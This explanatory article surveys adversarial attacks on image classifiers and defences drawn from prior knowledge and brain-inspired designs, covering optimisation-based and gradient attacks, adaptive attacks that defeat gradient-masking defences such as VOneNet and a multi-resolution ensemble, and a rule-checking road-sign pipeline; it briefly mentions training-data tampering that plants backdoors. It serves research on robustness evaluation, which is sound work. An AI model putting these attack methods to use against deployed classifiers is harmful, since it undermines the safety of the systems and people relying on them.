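# Brain-inspired and knowledge-informed AI systems as a route to adversarial defence, explainability and few-shot learning

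## Three weaknesses of deep networks and the proposal to cure them together

A deep neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an answer by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until most of its answers on a large set of examples are right, without anyone writing the rules it follows. A knowledge-informed model is trained and also given explicit human knowledge, such as rules or a list of an object's parts. A brain-inspired network has a structure, training signal or learning rule based on findings about the brain. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind, in which memories, perception, learning and reasoning work together.

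Interest in adding knowledge and brain-like processing to deep networks comes from three weaknesses of ordinary networks. Small deliberate changes to an input can make them fail, they give no reasons that a person could read, and they usually need many examples of whatever they are to recognise. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) surveys the work behind the proposal that these additions relieve all three. The proposal is bold because an opponent's attack, a reader's need for reasons and a shortage of data look like unrelated problems.

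### Small changes that alter the answer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. In their published AlexNet examples, the wrong label was always "ostrich". One of the photographs, which Mumuni and Mumuni reproduce, shows a truck, and the altered version looks the same to a person.

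The search is an optimisation problem. Let x be the image, a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, let f be the classifier and l the wrong label. The attacker wants the change r that

minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An exact solution is generally out of reach, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The first term penalises large changes, the second measures how far the network still is from answering l, and c sets the balance. Over 64 images the average distortion came to 0.0065 per pixel, less than two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

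Such changes do far more damage than random noise, although people often call them noise. On handwritten digits, random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%. Optimised changes with about a sixteenth of that strength reduced it to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker does not always need access to the target network.

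Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear arithmetic inside networks. A linear unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves every input by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₘ|). This total grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 of them, so the sum can change a lot even though no single pixel changes visibly. The paper also used this view to derive a fast attack, which computes once, for each pixel, the direction that raises the network's error and then moves all pixels one small step that way.

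An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Whether a model resists depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The most common limit for images is the L-infinity bound, which caps the change to any single value at ε: maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε. With ε = 8/255, a pixel whose red value is 120 may take any red value from 112 to 128, and every other value may move by up to 8 steps at the same time. An L2 bound caps the length ‖r‖₂ of the whole change. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, so the usual L2 limit of 0.5 is much stricter on the attacker. Other threat models allow an attacker to put a conspicuous sticker on an object or tamper with the training data. Tampering can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour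 that a trigger in the input later sets off.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors. On both measures, a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Some defences only hide the gradients an attacker would follow, a fault known as gradient masking. A serious test therefore uses an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets.

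The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples made during training. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise the average over training pairs (x, y) of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y).

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst permitted change δ, and the outer minimum is ordinary training against that attacker. Mumuni and Mumuni object that the method needs many adversarial examples, can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs and works only against the kinds of attack it trained on. Certified robustness is stronger because it mathematically guarantees that no change within a stated size can alter the output. One way to obtain it is to compute, for all permitted changes at once, a lower limit on the score of the right class and an upper limit on the score of every other class. If the lower limit exceeds all the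 upper limits, no attack within the bound can succeed. This requires more computation and also reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Most comparisons of these defences use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the standard tool of the public leaderboard RobustBench (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without adversarial defences below 10% accuracy (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table combines his figures with the top RobustBench entries as of April 2026. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of tiny images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

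| Benchmark | L-infinity bound | Most robust model, unaltered images | Same model under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The best defended model still fails on more than a quarter of the easiest dataset under changes that people barely notice, and it is less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. Part of the accuracy gap in the table reflects better designs among the ordinary models. When Bunzel matched architectures, using a close relative where no exact match existed, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. He also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The standings for 2025 and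 2026 are therefore effectively those of 2024, though it is hard to tell from a leaderboard whether progress slowed or people submitted fewer models.

A fixed test cannot replace an adaptive one, as the MeanSparse entry shows. MeanSparse, a filter added to an already trained network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the best result on the list. An attack that took the filter into account cut this to 73.10%, below the score of the model now in first place. RobustBench records a similar fall on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The ImageNet figure in the table is also for a MeanSparse model and comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may be a little high.

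### Answers without readable reasons

A network outputs a label and a score but no reason for either. In one example from Mumuni and Mumuni, a network correctly diagnosed COVID-19 from a chest X-ray. Grad-CAM, a method that colours the image regions that most influence a network's output, highlighted the words "PORTABLE UPRIGHT" printed in a corner of the picture. Those words happened to appear with positive cases in the training data.

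A single heatmap is weak evidence that a network relies on shortcuts, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested for them experimentally in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks similar to published COVID-19 detectors on 112,120 negative images from one American hospital and 408 positive images from journal figures and websites. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis. They lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers also swapped the printed left/right markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker from the positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and the one from the negative image lowered them, while swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

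An earlier case suggests how strong such a giveaway can be. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that networks could identify the hospital system behind an X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one hospital and 1.2% of those from another. Ranking patients by hospital alone placed a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it 86% of the time.

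These failures are a good reason to want networks to explain their predictions, but less clearly a reason to build knowledge into them. DeGrave and colleagues found the fault by applying heatmaps, image-generating networks and cut-and-paste edits to ordinary networks, and their main remedies were better data collection and a better-chosen prediction task. Mumuni and Mumuni stress that heatmaps show where a network responded but not why, so a network whose heatmap centres on the lungs could still have made its prediction for the wrong reason.

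### New categories from a description

In zero-shot learning, a system handles a new category or task from a description alone. Mumuni and Mumuni give the example of someone who knows house cats and is told that a tiger is a big cat with black and yellow stripes. That person can probably recognise the first tiger they meet. In few-shot learning, the system gets a handful of examples. A standard image classifier can do neither without further work, because its last layer has outputs only for the categories in its training set.

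The older remedy is to describe every category by a list of attributes and learn a mapping between images and attributes, so that a new animal needs only a new list. Such systems tend to favour the categories they trained on, which lowers their accuracy most when a test mixes old and new categories. The survey's discussion of this subject is largely about a newer remedy, large models pre-trained on text and images from the web, such as the image-and-caption model CLIP. It counts what these models learn as "implicit knowledge". This is a generous use of the word, because it makes the proposal include its main rival, the view that enough data and computing power produce these abilities without anyone writing knowledge down.

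### What the proposal adds

Explicit knowledge comes in several forms. A logic rule states something that must hold, for example that every tiger is a cat. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, often as triples such as (Argentina, WinnerOf, WorldCup). A part-based model represents an object by its named parts and how they fit together, so a wing, a beak and a tail in the right places count as a bird. The brain-inspired additions instead change how a network processes or learns, and need not contain any statement a person could read.

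In most of the designs with explicit knowledge, a neural network takes an input and outputs concepts, which are intermediate properties with human names, such as "striped" or "hooked beak", each with a probability. Explicit rules or a program then compute the answer from the concepts. A system that uses a network to recognise and rules to reason in this way is called neuro-symbolic. The concept bottleneck model is closely related. It must also predict named concepts first, but it may learn the final step from data.

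Suppose the network assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.97 for "cat-like", 0.95 for "striped" and 0.90 for "large". The rule for a tiger requires all three, so if they are independent, the probability of a tiger is their product, about 0.83. Together, the concepts and the rule explain the classification. Adding a new animal requires a new rule but no new photographs, provided the network can already recognise the concepts in that rule. An attacker who wants the animal classified as an ostrich has to alter several concepts consistently, instead of just one label.

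Each of these benefits depends on the network that detects the concepts, which is itself a deep network that an attacker can target. Its output for "striped" may also respond to something other than stripes. A model that has learned the wrong concepts in this way but still obeys the rules and answers correctly is using a reasoning shortcut, and its score will not reveal the error.

The rules can also enter at different points. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) describe a range from separate neural and symbolic modules to systems that translate the rules into the network's weights. Logic Tensor Networks lie in between. They give each rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and add a penalty to the training loss when that degree is low. The choice matters for the promises above because a rule that acts only through the training loss shapes the weights but does not check any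 answer after training.

### From the third wave to the 2024 survey

Researchers had worked on combining neural networks and logic for about two decades before 2020. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did much to shape the public version of the argument. John Launchbury, who headed its Information Innovation Office, divided AI into three waves in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The first wave was handcrafted knowledge, the second was statistical learning, and the third was to be "contextual adaptation", in which systems build explanatory models of the world. *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides by Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, uses the same three names.

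Launchbury's essay already describes all three weaknesses. In its first example, a slight distortion to an image of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon with 99% certainty. In the second, a classifier can justify the label "cat" only by its having the highest probability, whereas a person would mention ears, paws and fur. In the third, a handwriting recogniser is trained on 50,000 or 100,000 examples, but a child may need only one or two. Technica Curiosa also carried a remedy for this last problem, a model of how the hand moves when it writes each character. In September 2018, the agency funded the idea when DARPA (2018) announced a $2 billion campaign aimed at contextual reasoning.

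Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University and two colleagues made a similar case in China in 2020 for what they called a "third generation" of AI. In their scheme, the first generation ran on symbolic knowledge and the second on data. The third would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power, and they expected it to be explainable and robust.

In the same year d'Avila Garcez and Lamb gave the advocates' general case in more technical terms. They list brittleness under attack, lack of explainability and an excessive need for data as the standing criticisms of deep learning. They propose adding a layer of sound reasoning on top of it, and compare the pair to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Their best example is a network that adds two handwritten digits. Once the task is known to be addition, it makes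 sense to hand that step to a symbolic program, which is exact and works for numbers of any size. This seems right as an argument about generalising beyond the training data, but the arrangement gives much less protection against an attacker, who can corrupt the reading of the digits without touching the addition. They also grant the great practical value of ordinary gradient-based learning, so they are arguing for combining the two approaches, not for returning to handwritten rules.

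Mumuni and Mumuni brought the three goals together in a survey in March 2024 and broadened the proposed solution to include brain-inspired networks and cognitive architectures. They concede that most such architectures do not explicitly state any of the three goals.

### The argument and the state of its evidence

The survey argues that people can cope with altered images, give reasons and learn from few examples because they have knowledge, reasoning and a certain kind of brain, and that machines with the same features should therefore gain the same abilities. It makes this inference for attacks in almost one step, arguing that because most attacks pose no problem to people, giving a network human-like reasoning and perception "implicitly constitutes adversarial defense".

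One claim here that needs evidence is that people get these abilities from knowledge, reasoning or some known feature of the brain. The survey can cite psychological work on how people recognise objects by their parts. But the comparison with machines is uneven, because attackers compute their changes against a particular network and not against a particular person's visual system. On explainability, the survey itself notes that people do not necessarily need to explain their decisions.

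The other step in the argument is that an engineered copy of the human ingredient brings the human benefit with it, even when an attacker knows the copy is there. The survey itself reports that Sucholutsky and Griffiths found a U-shaped relation between a network's performance and its agreement with human judgements of similarity. Networks with moderate agreement were less robust and worse at few-shot learning than those with little agreement, and only high agreement helped. If that holds widely, a partial copy could be worse than none. The survey also accepts that attackers who know the rationale of a knowledge-based defence can mount effective counter-attacks, and proposes "smokescreens" to conceal how the defence works. This is an odd remedy, because testing a defence against adaptive attacks means giving the attacker full knowledge of it, and a method that depends on secrecy fails that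 test.

The survey's summary table does not settle the matter either. It lists 28 knowledge-informed methods and marks whether each offers explainability, adversarial robustness, or zero- or few-shot learning, along with its effect on accuracy. The entries come from papers with different data, tasks and baselines, and the accuracy figures are from each method's most favourable setting. One concept bottleneck model, for instance, is listed with a gain of 14.5% and a note that experts could intervene to correct its concepts. The ticks for robustness are not based on a standard threat model. Mumuni and Mumuni acknowledge that "the performance figures are not relevant for comparison purposes". Only one of the 28 methods, a part-based system named Recognition as Part Composition, has a tick for all three goals, and the table gives no figure for its accuracy on unaltered images.

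## An image classifier with a model of the visual cortex in front

The most direct way to make a network brain-like is to replace part of it with a model of the brain. Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues did this in 2020 with VOneNet, an image classifier whose first layer imitates the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The rest of VOneNet is an ordinary convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across a picture to classify it. Mumuni and Mumuni count biological realism in a network's architecture among the main brain-inspired approaches. They also concede that brain-inspired networks are less accurate than conventional ones, which they attribute to incomplete knowledge of the brain. That explanation is probably weakest for V1, which neuroscientists have studied for decades, so VOneNet is a fair test of the brain-inspired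 approach.

### The front end, stage by stage

A V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field and prefers edges or stripes of a particular angle and width. Neuroscientists usually describe this preference with a Gabor filter, a patch of stripes that fades out towards its borders:

G(x, y) = exp(−x′²/(2σ₁²) − y′²/(2σ₂²)) · cos(2πf x′ + φ),

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The angle θ sets the orientation of the stripes, f their spacing and φ their position within the patch, while σ₁ and σ₂ set the patch's size and shape. At every position in the image, VOneNet multiplies the pixel values by the filter values and adds up the products. The sum s is large where the image contains a matching edge.

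An image classifier normally learns its filter values during training, but VOneNet draws the orientations, spacings and patch shapes of its filters at random from distributions that physiologists measured in V1, and then never changes them. Su and Kempe (2023) describe this design in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, a study that set out to test it.

The next stage imitates two types of V1 cell. A simple cell outputs max(0, s), so it responds to its preferred pattern but not to the same pattern with light and dark reversed. A complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart and outputs a value proportional to √(s₁² + s₂²), which is large for a matching stripe anywhere within the patch.

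Then comes noise. A monkey's V1 neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the animal views the same image, and the variance of the count roughly equals its mean. A neuron that averages 4 spikes will typically be off by about 2. VOneNet copies this by replacing each response z with

z + N(0, |az + b|)/a,

where N(0, v) is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. The constants a and b convert the network's numbers into the spike counts of real V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds. An ordinary network, trained in the usual way, classifies the noisy result.

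### The front end under attack

Dapello and colleagues reported that the front end made classifiers of ImageNet photographs more robust to attacks and to everyday corruptions such as noise and blur. According to Su and Kempe, it seemed to rival adversarial training against attacks only because the attacks were limited to half of one brightness step, a sixteenth of the standard strength of 8/255.

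Su and Kempe repeated the test on CIFAR-10 at the full 8/255. They put the VOne front end before a small three-layer network and also tried versions with simpler noise or none. For comparison, they used a front end built from wavelets, a standard mathematical set of filters at several scales that needs no measurements from monkeys. The table shows some of their results. The gradient attack takes 20 small steps in the direction that raises the network's error.

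| Model | Unaltered images | Gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOne, neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOne, noise without the rescaling to spike counts | 63.4% | 0.7% | 10.6% |
| VOne, constant noise (0.35) | 63.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| VOne, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets, constant noise (0.2) | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
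| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The last column is misleading if read alone, because it puts VOneNet slightly ahead of adversarial training. AutoAttack is normally stronger than the simple gradient attack, yet it reduced accuracy less on all the noisy models, which suggests that it handles randomness badly. A model's robust accuracy can be no higher than its lowest accuracy under any permitted attack, so VOneNet has at most 9.5%, the wavelet model 24.8% and the adversarially trained network 26.2%. VOneNet's figure is above the undefended network's zero but below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The wavelet model comes close to adversarial training but loses 12 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images.

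Tests of individual components are stronger evidence against the theory than the overall results. Removing the noise eliminated nearly all the robustness, and so did making the noise less like that of real neurons. Su and Kempe found that no component of the front end gave meaningful robustness by itself. These results don't show that the biological details matter, because wavelets with plain constant noise did much better. Su and Kempe's network was small and its accuracy on ordinary images was low, so a larger VOneNet might do better.

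Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to include seven larger VOne models in a comparison but dropped them all because AutoAttack would not run on models that altered or masked their gradients. They suspect that earlier studies overestimated the robustness of these models. The failed runs don't show how robust the models are, but the suspicion is consistent with Su and Kempe's numbers.

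The evidence for the biological design is stronger for everyday corruptions. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), robustness to corruptions fell by 8.72% in relative terms when the filter settings were drawn evenly from their possible ranges instead of from the measured distributions. A successor design, in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), adds a model of the processing before signals reach the cortex, and again improves results on corrupted images. These gains are weak evidence of protection against attacks, because blur and random noise are not aimed at a network's weak points.

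### Training on brain recordings and agreement with people

Researchers can also train a network to reproduce recorded brain activity instead of building a model of part of the brain by hand. Hoak and colleagues cite work from 2019 that added neural recordings to the training signal and found the resulting networks more robust. In 2022 and 2023, Dapello and colleagues trained networks to classify objects while also matching recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaques, a late stage of visual processing whose neurons respond to objects. Networks that matched IT more closely also agreed better with human behaviour and resisted attacks better. However, these gains did not extend to kinds of object outside the training set, which an attacker is free to choose.

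*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) shows that matching the brain does not guarantee stability in a common type of brain model. Such a model predicts a brain scan from a learned weighted sum of an existing network's internal activity. McNeal and Ratan Murty built these models from 14 networks, using scans of four people who each viewed the same 1,000 images. The models predicted activity in regions selective for faces, bodies and scenes about equally well. Yet changes to an image too small for people to notice could push a model's prediction far outside the normal range. Models built on adversarially trained networks were much steadier at similar predictive accuracy, so the steadiness came from the adversarial training and not from the match to the brain data.

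Hoak and colleagues tested whether image models that are more similar to the brain are also more robust to attack. They scored 118 models on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a public library of tests that compare models with primate brain recordings, human behaviour and performance on altered images. They then attacked the models with changes of at most 1/255, weak enough that many models kept some accuracy. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the weakest attack and no significant share at stronger ones. Some individual benchmarks explained much more, particularly those on how V1 and V2, the next visual area, respond to textures, and on whether a model classifies by shape or by texture. These are correlations among existing models, so they do not establish that giving a model a preference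 for shape would protect it.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a more complicated link. They measure agreement by questions of the form "is object i more like j or more like k?" Suppose a teacher describes a new object to a student through the answers to such questions, and the student's own view of similarity differs from the teacher's on a fraction ε of them. Each answer then carries only

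C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information, and the number of answers needed grows as 1/C. With 10% disagreement the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with none. With 40% it needs about 34 times as many, and at 50% no number is enough. Beyond that the requirement falls again, because a student who is wrong 90% of the time can reverse every answer. Learning from few examples should therefore be easiest at high or low agreement and hardest in between.

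The measurements fit this U-shape. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people, then had each model learn the categories of CIFAR-100 from 1 to 80 examples per category. The models that agreed most with people learned best at every number of examples, and models with moderate agreement did worse than those with high or low agreement. However, I would not rely heavily on the theory for the models with low agreement.

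It requires models that disagree with people on more than half of the questions. A model whose measure of similarity was unrelated to the human one would disagree with them on 50%, which is the worst point.

The robustness result is narrower than the survey's summary suggests. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report the U-shape for few-shot learning. For robustness, they report that highly aligned models did better on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that most classifiers get wrong, and on drawings and other renditions of familiar objects. These tests do not use perturbations computed to fool a particular model, so they do not measure robust accuracy under a threat model.

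### Many resolutions and layers that vote

In August 2024 a second defence based on human vision produced far better initial results than VOneNet. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, started from how people see. The eye makes constant small movements, and its resolution falls away from the centre of the visual field, so people classify a scene from a stream of shifted and blurred versions rather than a single still frame. The paper suggested that this makes human vision robust as well as keeping the image from fading.

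Their classifier imitates the stream by taking several versions of an image at once. For CIFAR images, which are 32 pixels square, it makes copies at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels. It adds random noise, shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels and slightly changes contrast and colour. It then stacks the copies into one input with 12 channels instead of the usual three.

The other part of the design uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a small classifier to each layer and found that an attack on the final answer hardly affected most of the earlier layers, so they combined the layers' predictions by vote. For example, if the network's final answer for an altered photograph of a dog was "car", the classifiers on the middle layers still mostly labelled it "dog".

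If the layers' scores were averaged, an attacker could win by pushing one layer to an extreme. Suppose two layers score "dog" and "car" at (5, 1) and (4, 1), and an attack makes a third layer score them at (0, 20). The averages are 3 and 7.3, so "car" wins. The CrossMax voting rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, giving (0, −4), (0, −3) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, which changes nothing here. Finally, it takes a middle-ranking score for each class, here the median, instead of the average. This gives 0 for "dog" and −3 for "car", so "dog" wins.

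Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the best version without adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The best adversarially trained models at the time reached 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the new model's accuracy to about 78% and 51%, which would have put it first on both datasets. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that the changes an attack made to an image often looked to people like the target class. They took this as support for their hypothesis that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust.

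In one of their own tests, with ten separately trained networks and changes of up to 4/255, CrossMax gave a robust accuracy of 22%, but swapping the order of its two subtractions reduced this to zero. This may have been a warning, because the order changes the arithmetic an attack has to work through but not what the networks have learned.

### Gradient masking and the second evaluation

Most attacks alter an image in small steps that increase the network's error. They choose each step using the gradient, which measures how fast the error rises as each pixel changes. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient no longer points towards nearby inputs that the model gets wrong. Randomness can make the gradient different at every step, and some operations make it nearly zero or make it vary sharply between similar images. The attack then stalls and the measured robust accuracy is high, but the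 inputs that the model gets wrong still exist and a different attack may find them.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found both problems in this design. The error surface around an image was extremely spiky, but it became much smoother when they held the random alterations fixed. CrossMax masked the gradients further. They also tested the original evaluation on a model modified so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find all of these examples, but the original evaluation found only 60% of them.

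Their adaptive attack combined known techniques that account for the randomness and the voting rule. The models they attacked, which they had trained with the published code, scored 88.9% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 64.1% on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.8% under AutoAttack to 10.9% under the adaptive attack, about what guessing would give. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 47.9% to 13.6%, which is well above the 1% expected from guessing but less than a third of what adversarial training achieves.

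An early version of the evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but Fort found that its code applied the 8/255 limit again in each of up to 20 rounds, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and their figures above come from the corrected version. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that used all 54 layers, under Fort's own correctly limited attack. That result is more favourable than theirs but still less than half of the original 48%.

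This result also counts against the hypothesis about readable attacks. Many robust models have adversarial examples that make sense to people, but so did this model, which was not very robust. Zhang and colleagues conclude that arguments from the human visual system can help in designing a defence but are not reliable evidence that it works.

### How robust brains are

Both designs assume that primate vision resists the kind of image changes that fool a neural network. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested this on neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They could not compute gradients through the monkey's brain, so they fitted a network to the recorded responses, used it to compute image changes, and showed the monkey the changed images. Over six days, each day's recordings improved the network's fit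 for the next.

For each recording site they measured

s(ε) = average over images x of max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)|,

where r is the site's firing rate, and divided it by the normal variation of that rate across unaltered images. IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network. But they were slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks. The comparison even favours the brain, because the attack on it relied on an imperfect model and could only find a minimum for its sensitivity.

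Sites responded more to some image categories than to others. One, for example, responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs. Across 17 sites, a change with an average L2 length of 4.0 made an image from a site's least preferred category evoke as strong a response as one from its favourite. For comparison, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1. Sites responded even to changes of length 1, which people detected with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

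Researchers disagree about how much this result reveals about perception. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, argue that the brain may represent an object by the joint activity of many neurons, so disturbing one of them need not disturb recognition. They assume that the monkey still recognised the dog. Guo and colleagues had already suggested that a later stage might correct the errors, or that primate recognition might be less robust than it seems. The objection is a good one, but it also weakens the case for copying the brain neuron by neuron, because if the protection comes from how the brain combines its neurons, a network that matches single-neuron responses may not reproduce it.

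Studies of behaviour have mostly used larger changes. Guo and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which changes of up to 32/255, a length of about 48.7, swayed people who saw the images only briefly. They point out that above a length of 20 an experimenter could simply paste a piece of the target object into the picture. Changes computed against adversarially trained networks gave more striking results. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people sorted images into nine categories, and at a length of 30 about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original category. Small changes computed against ordinary networks had very little effect on people.

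A length of 30 is about two and a half times what the 8/255 limit allows in an image 224 pixels square, so this result does not show that people fail under the standard threat model. It may not show that they fail at all, because if a change makes a dog look like a bird to nearly everyone, the picture arguably no longer shows a dog. Fort raised the same difficulty at the standard limit in a lecture, where he showed two images of 32 by 32 pixels that his attack had altered by no more than 8/255. Given a short list of classes, the audience agreed with the model that a house was a road and the sea was a mountain. Two chosen images are weak evidence, but images this small give people little detail to judge by.

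*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) argues mathematically that no classifier can resist every small change. The limits it derives hold for any way of sorting all possible images into categories, and therefore for human vision too. Its example of a small change that matters to people is a line drawing laid over a photograph. On this view, a faithful copy of human vision should share human sensitivities, and complete robustness would suggest that the copy was inaccurate. No one can yet test whether people would resist changes computed precisely against their own visual systems.

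### Whether robust networks become brain-like

Conversely, adversarial training could make networks more like brains. Such networks have been used to alter people's answers and the responses of monkey neurons, which suggests this. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that image changes computed against brain models built on robust networks also worked on other models and altered the images in meaningful ways, while those computed against models built on ordinary networks did neither. They propose that robust networks capture the kinds of image change to which the brain is sensitive, though they tested this on models of brain activity and leave the test on brains to future experiments.

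*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks directly with recordings from monkeys' IT and V4, a visual area that feeds into IT, and the results were less encouraging. The networks were no more similar to the monkeys' brains than ordinary networks were, although adversarial training had made them much less similar to ordinary networks.

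Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers with human judgement. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one labelling a picture "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time on the same pictures.

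Each picture compared two classifiers, and whichever label a person chose matched exactly one of them, so the average score across the four classifiers had to be about 50%. A single classifier with human-like categories could still have stood out. Reznik and colleagues found in a simulation that such a classifier would have scored above 85%, but all four scored near 50%.

The results for 17 other robust classifiers are free of this constraint because those classifiers played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people more often. Adversarial training keeps a network's answers stable only within a small distance of its training images, and the pictures in this test lay outside that range.

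## Logic rules that check a classifier: road signs and language-model filters

Traffic law fixes the shape, border and content of every road sign, so a driver can recognise a stop sign from its octagon even when stickers cover the lettering. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, tried to give an image classifier the same fallback. Their system, KEMLP, leaves the classifier as it is and checks its answer against rules that a person can read, without trying to imitate the brain.

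### How KEMLP weighs an answer

KEMLP has a main classifier that names the sign and a set of auxiliary detectors that each check for one feature, such as an octagonal border or the number 50. Two kinds of rule connect these features to the signs. Under a permissive rule, a feature is enough to identify a class, so if a sign is an octagon, it is a stop sign. Under a preventative rule, a class requires a feature, so if a sign is a stop sign, it must be an octagon. For many signs, the two rules need different features. A 50 limit sign must have a round red border, but other signs have one too, so the permissive rule has to use the digits.

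Detectors make mistakes too, so KEMLP treats the rules as weighted evidence. Let o be a possible answer to "is this a stop sign?" (1 for yes, 0 for no), s\* the main classifier's answer, and sᵢ and sⱼ the outputs of the permissive and preventative detectors. Then

P(o) ∝ exp( b_o + w\*·1[o = s\*] + Σᵢ wᵢ·1[sᵢ ⇒ o] + Σⱼ wⱼ·1[o ⇒ sⱼ] ),

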